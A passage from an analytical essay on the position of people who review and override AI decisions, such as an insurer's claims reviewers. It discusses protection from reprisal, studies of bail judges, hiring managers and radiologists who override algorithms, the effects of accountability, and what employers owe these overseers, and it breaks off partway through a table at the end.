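Suppose instead that she obtains the rotas and override rates of the whole team. The ten reviewers who override most have worked 45 weekends between them, against an expected 30. Chance would produce a result that lopsided only about once in a thousand times. She could not have found this without the employer's records, so the directive's rule on disclosure may help an overseer more than its broad wording on adverse treatment. The Right to Override Act's ban on sharing override data would not prevent the disclosure, since it has an exception for legal actions over a violation of the law.

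If the evidence is suggestive but incomplete, the outcome depends on the burden of proof. The Right to Override Act borrows its test from an American law that protects aviation whistleblowers. The worker must show that her protected conduct was a contributing factor in what happened to her. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. SB 53 uses a similar test. The insurer would probably fail to meet this burden if its rota manager has no record of why he chose her for six weekends.

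The bill expressly applies this test only to complaints that go through the Labor Department. For a private lawsuit it does not specify who must prove what, and a court might put more of the burden on the worker. If so, she would do better to start with the department, though a lawsuit could bring her damages and the department's fines would not.

Reprisal is sometimes unintended. In 2020 a court in Bologna found that the software the delivery company Deliveroo used to give riders access to shifts was discriminatory. Riders with lower reliability scores had to choose their shifts later, and the software treated absence because of illness or a strike the same as failing to turn up without a reason.

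An insurer's rota software could do the same to an overseer. If it gives the best shifts to reviewers who close the most claims, and correcting the AI takes longer than accepting its output, the reviewers who correct it most will get the worst shifts, even though no manager has looked at their overrides. Under a test based on contributing factors, a reviewer would have a fair argument, because her overrides led to the worse shifts. A test based on the employer's motive would be harder to meet, because the employer could truthfully say it was rewarding speed.

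Contractors face a further problem, since an employer can punish them without dismissing them. A hospital that dislikes an agency nurse's overrides can stop asking for her. SB 53 protects only employees. The Right to Override Act covers anyone a hospital pays for work, as well as doctors who only have the right to admit patients there. Its clause on inaction could cover a hospital's decision not to renew a contract. In *Leistritz*, the Court of Justice held that Article 38(3) protects a data protection officer whether she is an employee or works under a service contract.

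The directive protects "the persons charged by the digital labour platform with the function of oversight", and this wording does not require them to be employees. It leaves open how the protection applies when an outside company employs the overseers. If the platform asks that company to replace an overseer who reopens too many accounts, the dismissal comes from her own employer. National laws would have to bind both companies to prevent this, and a platform can always choose an outside company whose overseers reopen so few accounts that it has no reason to ask.

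### Blame from outside the employer

Patients, courts and voters can also penalize people for overriding an AI system, and none of these protections restrains them. The best evidence comes from studies of how the public judges doctors.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave one of four scenarios to each of about 2,000 American adults. An AI system advised a doctor to provide either standard or non-standard care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and participants judged how reasonable that decision was. When the system recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favorably than those who rejected it. When it recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care offered doctors no similar protection.

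Part of the first result has nothing to do with AI, because a doctor who rejects advice to provide standard care provides unusual care instead. The second result is harder to explain that way, because the doctor who kept to standard care did not look clearly safer. The system's recommendation seems to have made an unusual treatment look more reasonable. A doctor who believes the system's unusual advice is wrong therefore cannot count on standard care to protect him if the patient does badly.

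Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, gave participants a case in which a patient was suing a radiologist for missing an abnormality on a scan. For a missed brain bleed, about 73 per cent sided with the patient if an AI system had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, compared with 50 per cent if the system had missed it too. For a missed cancer, the figures were about 79 and 64 per cent. When participants learned that half of the system's positive findings were false alarms, support for the patient in the brain-bleed case fell to about the same level as when the system had missed the bleed. This information had a much smaller effect in the cancer case.

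These results put pressure on a radiologist to accept the system's flags. When it flags a bleed that he does not see, he can go along with it, and if the alarm is false the patient usually has a further scan and a lawsuit seldom follows. If he dismisses the flag and is wrong, he faces the 73 per cent. Suppose a false alarm is a tenth as bad for him as a missed bleed, so that A is 0.1 and B is 1. He will then dismiss a flag only when he is about 91 per cent sure that it is false. That may be right for patients, since a missed bleed can kill, but it would be a bad rule for a system whose false alarms led to surgery.

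Participants in both studies read short descriptions and answered alone. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another, and many claims settle before reaching a jury. The studies are therefore better evidence of what a doctor might fear than of what a court would award. The finding about false alarms is encouraging because it suggests that a hospital can help defend a doctor who disagreed with its system by measuring and recording the system's error rate. The claims reviewer has less to fear from juries, since a patient would normally sue the insurer, not her.

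Evidence from judges is different because they have no manager or quota. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where a risk score sorted defendants into levels and a 2011 reform added a recommendation to release those at the lower levels without money bail. Judges received the recommendation in some cases and not in others, so Albright could separate its effect from that of the score. Among borderline defendants, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by about 40 per cent.

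Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. Kentucky elects its judges, and if a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the mistake is visible and voters may remember it. A judge who followed an official recommendation can point to it. In the inequality, the recommendation lowers A, the judge's loss from accepting a wrong output. If A falls from 1 to 0.5 while B stays at 1 and there is no reprisal, the threshold for overriding rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

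The data fit this explanation, but they cannot show what the judges were thinking, and some may have taken the recommendation as advice about what the legislature wanted. The effect was not obviously harmful, since it led judges to release people they might otherwise have held only because a mistake would look bad. But a recommendation to be severe could give the same cover. Even at an insurer that would never punish her for changing a refusal, the claims reviewer has this cover whenever she accepts one, because she can always tell an angry patient that the system recommended it.

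## When overrides make decisions worse

An employer could object that protecting overseers makes it safer for them to override the system when it is right. If the system is usually right, overseers who feel free to depart from it, even careful ones, may reject more sound recommendations than bad ones, and may do so more often for some groups of people than for others.

Suppose the insurer's system is wrong on 5 per cent of claims, and the reviewer's judgement is good. She overrides 80 per cent of the wrong recommendations and only 10 per cent of the right ones. In 1,000 claims, she corrects 40 of the 50 errors but wrongly overturns 95 of the 950 correct recommendations. The insurer makes 105 wrong decisions, compared with 50 if she had accepted every recommendation.

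If *e* is the system's error rate, *h* the share of wrong recommendations she disagrees with and *f* the share of right ones, her overrides reduce the number of errors only if

*eh* > (1 − *e*)*f*

With *e* at 5 per cent and *h* at 80 per cent, *f* has to be below about 4.2 per cent for overrides to reduce errors overall. If the system is wrong on only 1 per cent of claims, *f* has to be below about 0.8 per cent. If it is wrong on 20 per cent, the original reviewer corrects 160 errors and spoils 80 sound recommendations, leaving 120 wrong decisions instead of 200. The objection is therefore strongest for accurate systems and for tasks in which people often see errors that aren't there.

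### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could still hire anyone they preferred. With the test in place, 445 managers hired about 91,000 of 400,000 applicants.

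The researchers measured how long people stayed, because the median worker left after 99 days and had spent the first several weeks in paid training. NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary of the research, reports that the test raised average job tenure by about 15 per cent.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an "exception" whenever a manager passed over a green applicant for a yellow one, or a yellow or green applicant for a red one. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even after the researchers allowed for the applicants' ratings. Their hires should have stayed longer if the managers had made exceptions only when an interview revealed something the test had missed.

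Nobody knows how long the rejected applicants would have stayed. The closest evidence is from green applicants whom recruiters passed over for a yellow one and later hired for another opening. They stayed about 8 per cent longer than the yellow applicants, according to Carrier Management (2015), a trade publication that covered an early version of the study. But they may differ from the green applicants who were never hired. The data also left out job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after a green one declined would seem to have made an exception. No experimenter varied how much discretion managers had, so the study compares managers who used their discretion differently.

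Managers might also have accepted shorter stays in return for better work. The researchers had data on hourly output for about a quarter of the hires and found no sign of this. Length of stay and hourly output don't measure whether a new worker was pleasant to customers or helped her colleagues.

### Judges who overruled a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm scored the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be rearrested before the case ended, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12 per cent of the release recommendations and 54 per cent of the detention recommendations.

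A judge may override because she is more lenient than the people who designed the algorithm, or because she thinks it has misjudged the defendant. To isolate the second reason, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80 defendants in 100, they compared the misconduct of those 80 with the misconduct expected from the 80 with the lowest risk scores. A judge who differed from the algorithm only in being more lenient would do exactly as well as the algorithm.

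On average, misconduct among the people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm, an increase of 15 per cent. Since defendants went free in about 83 per cent of cases, that is roughly 750 extra cases of misconduct. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than they would have by overriding it at random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

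These figures depend on an estimate of how detained defendants would have behaved if released, which nobody can observe. The court assigned cases to judges more or less by chance, so every judge saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, and the conduct of those people shows roughly how the whole group would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues extrapolated from these judges to the rest. Without this extrapolation, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent, depending on what one assumes about the detained defendants. The results held up under several other ways of extrapolating and several definitions of misconduct.

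The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a cap on overrides would have restricted both groups. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also became more likely to detain low-risk people after another judge's defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race.

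### Doctors, cadets and annotators

Studies of doctors give mixed evidence. According to Angelova and colleagues, Abaluck and others (2021) found that most departures from guidelines on atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, could not be justified by measurable differences in how treatment affects patients. Finkelstein and others (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more. Both studies concern written guidelines, which doctors can read and question more easily than the output of an AI system.

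*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) suggests that people can be too reluctant to accept AI advice. The experiment compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with members of the public. Participants made an identification, and some then received AI advice that contradicted it. Both groups rejected correct advice, a mistake researchers call *algorithm aversion*, significantly more often than they switched to wrong advice. The experiment didn't test whether people overlook things when the AI fails to mention them.

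People can also override too little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they thought well of AI. So whether overseers override too much or too little depends on the task and the working conditions, and an employer cannot infer it from another workplace.

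### Bias

Overrides can also treat people unequally. In Virginia, judges given a risk tool sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score, according to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023). In Kentucky, judges overrode lenient ratings unevenly, so a tool meant to reform bail widened the racial gap in releases and did not increase the total number. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes from such evidence that human discretion can add new bias to decisions instead of removing the algorithm's.

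This part of the objection is harder to answer than the part about accuracy, because more time or security would not make a biased judge fairer. But the objection does not show that discretion always has this effect. The best judges in the bail study made fairer decisions than the algorithm, and call workers in Allegheny County showed no comparable racial pattern when they departed from their screening tool. An employer that protects overrides should also check who benefits from them.

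### Why the averages do not settle the matter

If an employer concludes that its overseers' corrections are no better than chance, it should abolish the override duty and stop telling customers that a person checks each decision. It has no reason to keep the duty and punish people for performing it, because a duty to override makes sense only if some overrides are right. An employer that wants overrides only in rare, clear cases can describe those cases, such as a refusal for duplication when the notes show two dates, and protect the reviewers who act on them.

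The studies also measure the average override, while protection mostly adds overrides that fear would have prevented. In the earlier example, the threat of reprisal raised the overseer's threshold for overriding from 50 to 70 per cent certainty that the system was wrong. Suppose protection leads her to override in 100 extra cases where she puts the chance of error at 60 per cent. If her estimate is right, she corrects 60 errors and spoils 40 sound decisions. If she is overconfident and the system is wrong in only 30 cases, she corrects those and spoils 70 sound decisions. Whether protection makes decisions better or worse therefore depends on how accurately overseers judge the chance that the system is wrong.

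The bail judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and typically asked the defendant nothing. Their record is therefore weak evidence about a reviewer with 25 minutes and a file of treatment notes. But the best 10 per cent of judges worked under the same conditions, so lack of time cannot explain the whole difference. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, notes that the evidence that time pressure causes automation bias is also mixed. Better information may help more than extra time. Angelova and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal and others (2023) in which AI predictions made radiologists more accurate on average only when the radiologists also received contextual information.

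Whether the task is to establish a fact or predict an outcome probably matters more than either. A judge who suspects that a risk score is wrong can't confirm it from the file, but a claims reviewer who overrides only after finding two treatment dates will seldom overturn a sound recommendation. The hiring and bail studies are therefore much better evidence against broad discretion over predictions than against a duty to correct errors that someone can verify.

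Human judgement also serves purposes other than accuracy. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) lists reasons for letting people overrule an algorithm, including errors in its data, unusual cases, and the view that a person's decision is more legitimate and treats the defendant as an individual. These reasons carry less weight in the bail study than they would in sentencing, because the law required the bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. An insurer's obligations are narrow too, so a reviewer who pays an excluded claim out of sympathy for the patient has not corrected an error.

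### Holding a decision for a second look

An override can do less damage if it only suspends the decision. The reviewer who overrode 95 sound recommendations in 1,000 disagreed with the system 135 times. Suppose the insurer sends each of those disagreements to a second reviewer who is as accurate as she is, decides without seeing her view or the system's, and makes his mistakes independently of hers.

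| Procedure for 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly decided by the system | Errors corrected | Sound recommendations spoiled | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every recommendation | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Her override settles the claim | 40 | 95 | 105 |
| Her override holds the claim, and the second reviewer settles it | 32 | about 10 | about 28 |

The procedure loses 8 good corrections but removes most of the bad ones. At 25 minutes a file, it takes about 56 hours of work for every 1,000 claims. It helps less if the same ambiguous note misleads both reviewers, and if the second reviewer repeated all of the first's mistakes, the insurer would be back at 105 wrong decisions.

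The system's recommendation should not take effect while the claim waits for a second review, because her override would then be only a comment. If nobody reviews the claim by a set date, her decision should stand. Otherwise an insurer could defeat every override by leaving the second reviewer's post vacant.

As with the nurse's alerts, a hold is appropriate only when waiting is safe. A defendant whose bail decision is on hold, for example, waits in jail. In urgent cases, the organisation has to decide in advance which course is safer while somebody checks.

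### Whether accountability makes people check

Employers also want to hold overseers accountable for their decisions, and psychologists have studied since the 1990s whether this reduces automation bias. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a flight simulation in which 80 students monitored gauges, half of them with an automated aid. The students with the aid had learned that it could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. When the aid contradicted the gauges, they still followed it an average of 3.92 times out of 6. But they got more of the 100 events right than the students without the aid, 88.67 against 83.68, which makes the objection to overrides plausible.

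In a 2000 study by Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) still cites this result in its advice on working with AI. But in a simulator study reported in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, though this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

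Later experiments mostly support the idea. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 80 or 60 per cent of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid, unless the experimenters held them accountable.

*When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports six experiments with 1,370 people. In the first, participants played marketing staff who had to accept or reject four AI-written posts for a clothes shop, two of which contained false statements. Some had to verify everything thoroughly, justify their decisions and submit the posts to a manager. Others did only a basic check and had no manager to satisfy. People who felt less accountable were more complacent, and complacent people were more likely to accept the false posts. Complacency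 did not significantly affect whether people accepted the true posts, so the more vigilant participants weren't simply rejecting more of everything. A second experiment, with 160 retail workers, gave similar results.

The effect was modest. In the first experiment, accountability and previous experience with AI together explained about 7 per cent of the variation in complacency. The experiment also combined an instruction to be thorough, a manager's review and a demand for reasons, so it cannot show which of them worked. In a later experiment about refunds, low accountability increased complacency most when the task was complex and the workload heavy, but holding hurried reviewers accountable does not give them time to read the notes.

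It is unclear how far these findings apply to real jobs, because many experiments on automation bias used people with nothing at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, while the other four all used experts on tasks from their own field.

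Accountability can also make people follow the system's recommendations more often. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a re-election vote, bail judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Elections probably hold judges to account mainly for one kind of mistake, as in Kentucky, whereas participants in Le and Kunz's experiment had to justify both what they accepted and what they rejected.

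### What counts as good faith

An employer needs a standard that holds overseers to account without putting them at risk for every mistaken override. A good-faith standard can do this if employers know what counts as reasonable grounds. The overseer has to have looked at the relevant evidence, as far as her time allowed, and found a reason that a competent colleague could accept. That reason has to concern the purpose of the decision. "The notes show two dates" meets this standard, but "the system refuses too many people" does not, because it isn't about the claim in front of her. A sincere belief is not enough. A judge may honestly think that a defendant's race predicts misconduct, but she should not be protected if she overrides the system on that ground.

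When reviewers are judged by their reasons for a decision, luck does not count. A reviewer who relied on the second date acted in good faith even if the clinic invented it, while one who paid the claim without opening the file did not, even if the claim happened to be valid.

Some evidence supports judging people by results instead. Le and Kunz report that complacent people were less likely to accept false AI output when they were held accountable for the outcome than when they were held accountable for following the process. They suggest that people accountable for process may mistake following the steps for checking. That is a good reason not to rely on a form that records only whether the reviewer opened the notes. But in that experiment, as with duplicate claims, anyone who looked could find the correct answer, so a wrong result was good evidence of a poor check. By contrast, a bail judge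 can reason well and still see a defendant abscond. Employers can reasonably judge overseers by results when the file contained the answer, but should judge them by their reasons when it did not.

### Error and recklessness

Even a careful person sometimes misreads a date. An override based on that mistake has no reasonable ground, so the definition of good faith does not cover it, even though an employer ought to forgive it. Aviation and medicine use a broader approach called *just culture*. The EU's 2014 regulation on reporting aviation incidents defines it roughly as not punishing front-line staff for actions or decisions that fit their experience and training, while not tolerating gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. The practical reason is that people who expect punishment for honest mistakes hide them, and the organisation then cannot learn from them. Many hospitals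 add a middle category for risky habits that staff have stopped noticing.

| What the claims reviewer did | Category | A fair response |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on a date that the clinic had invented | Good-faith override | Nothing against her, and a question to the clinic |
| Misread 3 May as 8 May and paid a real duplicate | Error | Correct the payment, and see whether the notes are hard to read |
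| Stopped opening notes for small claims, as her colleagues had | Risky habit | Coaching, and a look at the workload that encouraged it |
| Paid every refusal for a week without reading any, after a warning | Recklessness | Discipline |
| Paid a friend's claim that she knew was false | Wilful violation | Discipline, and probably dismissal |

The same categories apply to a reviewer who accepts recommendations. If she had time to read 300 refusals, approving them all unread is as reckless as reversing them all unread. If the insurer disciplines reviewers only for reversing, the model of reprisal in the previous section predicts that they will approve.

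### Reviewing both kinds of decision

To apply these categories, an employer needs to know why the overseer acted. One line of explanation and a page number are usually enough, both for overrides and for a random sample of acceptances. The overseer learns that an acceptance was sampled only after she has decided. Someone outside her chain of management could then recheck equal numbers of overrides and acceptances.

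A small sample of overrides gives little information about how well one reviewer performs. If a recheck finds that 18 of a reviewer's 30 overrides were right, her true rate could plausibly be between about 42 and 78 per cent, so her overrides might be doing harm or a great deal of good. Angelova and colleagues had about 600 cases for each judge and still found most estimates too imprecise to identify how well an individual performed. An employer that ranks reviewers by the success of their overrides will mostly be rewarding and punishing them for chance results.

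A sample can still reveal a reviewer who never opens the file, because the access log shows whether she did. Across the whole team, it can show which kinds of override are usually right. If 90 per cent of the overrides on duplicate refusals are right, the insurer should repair the system. If only 30 per cent of those on medical necessity are right, it could send that category for a second look and let reviewers settle the duplicates themselves. The insurer can also use the sample to compare patients by race, sex or age, which no reviewer could do from her own files.

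## What employers owe, and what remains of the overseer's duty

Employers have a practical motive to recheck decisions fairly and to judge overseers by their reasons, because doing so will probably lead to better decisions. If an employer does neither, an overseer needs to know whether it owes her authority, time and protection from reprisal, and what her duty is until she has them.

### How the employer's duty follows from hers

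For the insurer and its claims reviewer, the argument has five steps:

1. The insurer owes each patient a decision that fits the policy.
2. It uses a system that sometimes decides wrongly, and assigns the reviewer to correct the errors.
3. She can correct them only if she has authority and time, and it is unfair to expect her to do it at the risk of her job.
4. The insurer controls these conditions and she does not.
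5. The insurer must therefore supply them, or stop relying on her and keep its promise to patients in some other way.

The patient bought the policy from the insurer, and the insurer still owes him a correct decision after it tells an employee to make sure he gets one. If she cannot correct a refusal, the insurer has not handed that task to anyone.

Onora O'Neill (2004) makes a similar point about poverty in *Global justice*. She argues that taking rights seriously means matching them with obligations that are feasible for whoever has to meet them. In *Justice Across Boundaries* she criticises theories that concentrate on rights and ignore the capacities of those who bear the obligations. She also observes that theorists often treat states as the primary agents of justice, which define and allocate what everyone else, as secondary agents, contributes. She objects to assuming that states must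 have the primary role, since some lack the power for it. Although O'Neill is writing about global justice, the distinction fits the insurer well. It defines the reviewer's job and allocates her hours, so if it promises patients that a person checks every decision, it has to make that check feasible.

The fourth step is mostly factual. According to DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary, deployers control who reviews decisions, how much time reviewers have, how the organisation measures productivity, and how it escalates disagreements. A software provider can build a good override button but cannot arrange any of this for its customers.

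The third step is weaker where it concerns protection, because a threatened reviewer can still override. The insurer's duty to protect her needs a further premise, that whoever gives an instruction should not make someone worse off for following it. Many legal systems apply a similar rule to agents, who can recover from their principal the losses they incur in carrying out instructions. Even if the reviewer's salary already pays her for the risk, as an insurer might reply, the patient never agreed to that bargain, and a higher salary would give the reviewer more to lose by correcting his claim.

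The fifth step allows the insurer to tell its reviewers to check only names and addresses, and to tell patients that nobody reads the treatment notes. The insurer would then owe the reviewers no time to read the notes, though it would still owe patients correct decisions. But it cannot fairly keep the override duty in the job description while withholding what reviewers need to perform it.

### Liability without control

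Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which people do little more than rubber-stamp a machine's decisions. One of his examples is the driver of a partly self-driving car, who takes around 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, which is too long in many emergencies. Another is the border police officer who receives a tip from software that screens passenger records. Wagner thinks officers are highly unlikely to ignore such tips. Yet he reports, based on conversations with people involved in these schemes, that officers are personally liable for mistaken searches.

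Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation: the operator's time, qualifications, liability, support, adaptation to the machine, information and authority. Liability is the least obvious. Wagner argues that the more of it an organisation places on an operator, the more likely it is that she is there to take the blame. A job description that makes the reviewer "fully responsible for the accuracy of all decisions" would therefore count as evidence against the insurer if the reviewer had forty seconds for each file.

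Wagner wants people to bear more liability the more control they have. If human involvement fell below certain minimum standards, a company could no longer avoid the rules on automated decisions by pointing to a person in the process. He hopes employers would then give those people more time and training so that their systems do not count as automated. He also expects that an operator with enough authority will regularly change the system's decisions, but this may not happen if the system is nearly always right.

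In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studies how the public and the press assign blame after accidents. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure she had limited control over, which protects the reputation of the technology.

Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error. The plant's managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the trouble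 started but had kept the reactor running. The operators made the accident worse, but they acted on wrong information from a control room that other people had designed.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the mid-1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form right after a highly publicised accident. If she is right, overseers are safest when a dated record of their working conditions exists before something goes wrong. Elish examined a few famous cases, so her work cannot show how often operators are blamed unfairly.

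An operator in a moral crumple zone can still be at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's built-in safety features, which would probably have braked in time, but within days the local police chief suggested that the company was not at fault and that the safety driver might be. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), investigators later found that she had been watching a television programme on her phone and that Uber's design did not do enough to keep her attentive.

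Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that oversight policies encourage this shift of blame from leaders to front-line staff. After facial recognition software led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the companies that produced the software blamed the officers. So did the police chief, who said that the detective and his commanding officer had been disciplined, although he had admitted that the software was wrong about 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the officers, because they chose to put such a system into use.

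Green would require a public agency, before adopting an algorithm, to write a report showing that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports any human oversight the agency proposes. The public would then review the report, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. An insurer has no electorate, but it could carry out the first stage. Before launch, it could plant 100 errors among old claims and have reviewers check the claims at the planned quota. If they caught 30 errors, the insurer could not honestly call its reviewers a reliable safeguard. Green doubts that people oversee algorithms well even when they are free to override them, so he would probably say that institutional standing is not enough, even if it is necessary.

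### A list that an outsider can check

The insurer could claim to support its reviewers without changing anything, so the duty needs a form that a works council, a regulator or a court can check. Five items cover institutional standing. In May 2026 the EDPS published a longer self-assessment list for EU institutions, *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which includes some of the same points.

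| What the employer supplies | What an inspector could ask to see | In the EDPS checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Written power to override and to halt | The job description, and corrections that lasted | Both powers |
| A time budget | Timed samples of careful checks, and enough staff for that many minutes per case | A maximum workload per shift, with no method for setting it |
| No conformity targets | Evaluation forms, bonus rules and managers' messages | No ban, though it suggests override frequency as an indicator |
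| Protection with a remedy | A rule against reprisal, and someone outside her line of management who can reverse one | Protection for halting, but no remedy |
| A record of what happened to those who overrode | Their evaluations, pay, shifts and departures, compared with those of colleagues | A log of overrides, but not of how the organisation treated the people who made them |

The EDPS checklist sets out a stronger power to halt an AI system than Article 26 of the AI Act does. Under the checklist, operators should be able to pause or stop the whole system when they suspect a systemic fault, "without risk of reprisal or adverse consequences". It has no equivalent wording for operators who override a single decision, which happens far more often. It does recommend looking for root causes instead of a scapegoat when something fails, which would help an overseer after a mistake.

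The EDPS checklist also covers measures that are not among the five items. It recommends training based on real failures, a second independent reviewer for decisions with serious effects, and regular planted errors to keep operators alert. These measures make overseers more competent and attentive, and employers need them too. The EDPS designed the checklist for reflection, not as a formal test of compliance, so an institution could tick every box and still break the law.

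The EDPS argued in a 2025 paper that operators can exercise control only if they do not fear explicit or implicit consequences for overriding. The paper also reports that some local managers in the Polish job centres discouraged or prohibited changes to the automated profiles because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The national rules gave counsellors formal authority to make those changes, but these managers kept them from using it freely.

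The paper also describes Robodebt, the Australian scheme that matched tax and welfare data between 2016 and 2019 and sent people demands for repayment. Many employees processed the notices without a proper review, partly because their performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy. The EDPS treats this as a problem of operators' intentions, which seems too generous to management, who set the targets. The paper cites an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. They were no more likely to follow fair AI recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Protection from reprisal alone would therefore not correct a bias that the employer profits from.

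Although the paper pays close attention to pressure, it proposes no ban on conformity targets and no redress for an operator whose employer punishes her. It also does not explain what she should do if the recommended conditions are missing.

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) gives the name "fictional human oversight" to arrangements in which a reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement. The researchers want organisations to test whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and "organizational protection" they need. Without these, a record that a human reviewed a decision is little evidence that anyone could have stopped a mistake. This is a perspective paper without new data, so it does not establish how common fictional oversight is.

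Kasneci and Kasneci suggest measuring the average review time, the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, and how often reviewers override or escalate. These figures would not show whether a company punishes people for overriding, so the list needs its fifth item. Suppose 12 of the insurer's 30 reviewers correct the system much more than the others. In one year five of the 12 leave, compared with three of the other 18. Chance alone would produce at least five departures among the 12 about 14 per cent of the time, so one year proves little. Chance would produce such a result three years running about 0.3 per cent of the time. Reviewers also leave for ordinary reasons, so someone independent of management should ask them why and keep the answers.

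### What the overseer still owes

An overseer without authority, time and protection from reprisal owes less, but she still has duties. How much she owes depends on how heavily each step would burden her and what harm it could prevent.

Reporting is usually the least demanding part of the overseer's duty. She needs no power over the decision, only knowledge of the fault and someone to tell. A useful report gives the case, the error, the date, and what prevented her from correcting it. It also puts the employer on notice. An insurer that has read "I cannot check more than 13 of my 40 claims" can no longer say it believed she was checking all of them. She should keep proof that she sent the report, but not copies of patients' files, which confidentiality rules may forbid her to take.

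If nobody responds, she should escalate. At the insurer, she could go to her manager's superior, the compliance team or the data protection officer, and then to a regulator. Reporting inside the company first is normally fair, since the person who can repair the system may not know about the fault. She has good reason to skip a level if the manager there ordered the practice, or if the harm will occur before he answers. The laws that protect reports usually specify who must receive them, so she should check before she writes to anyone outside the company.

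The duty not to certify something false is stricter than either of these. If the insurer's letters state that a named reviewer has examined a file she has not opened, she is helping to mislead the patient. She can ask the insurer to remove the statement, or decline to put her name to it. The pressure on her excuses this less than it would excuse failing to prevent someone else's error, because she would be doing wrong herself.

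A duty to resign is much harder to establish. If she leaves, the insurer may replace her with someone who never opens a file, and patients will lose the few corrections she could make. She may also need the income. Resigning becomes a duty only when the job requires her to take part in serious wrongdoing that she can neither limit nor expose from inside. Until then, she may ask for other work, or refuse the title of overseer while keeping her other tasks.

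An overseer may have to override the system even without protection from reprisal if the harm is grave and hard to reverse, she is confident that the system is wrong, and nobody with authority will act in time. If her employer then punished her, it would owe her an apology and should restore whatever she lost, because she did what it had asked of her.

### The reviewer with one condition missing

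Suppose the insurer's system makes two mistakes on the same day. It refuses the physiotherapy bill as a duplicate, and it stops paying for the drug that keeps a transplant patient from rejecting her new kidney. She has two days of tablets left. The table shows what the reviewer owes each patient if the insurer withholds authority, time or protection from reprisal but provides the other two.

| Missing condition | The physiotherapy bill | The transplant drug |
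|---|---|---|
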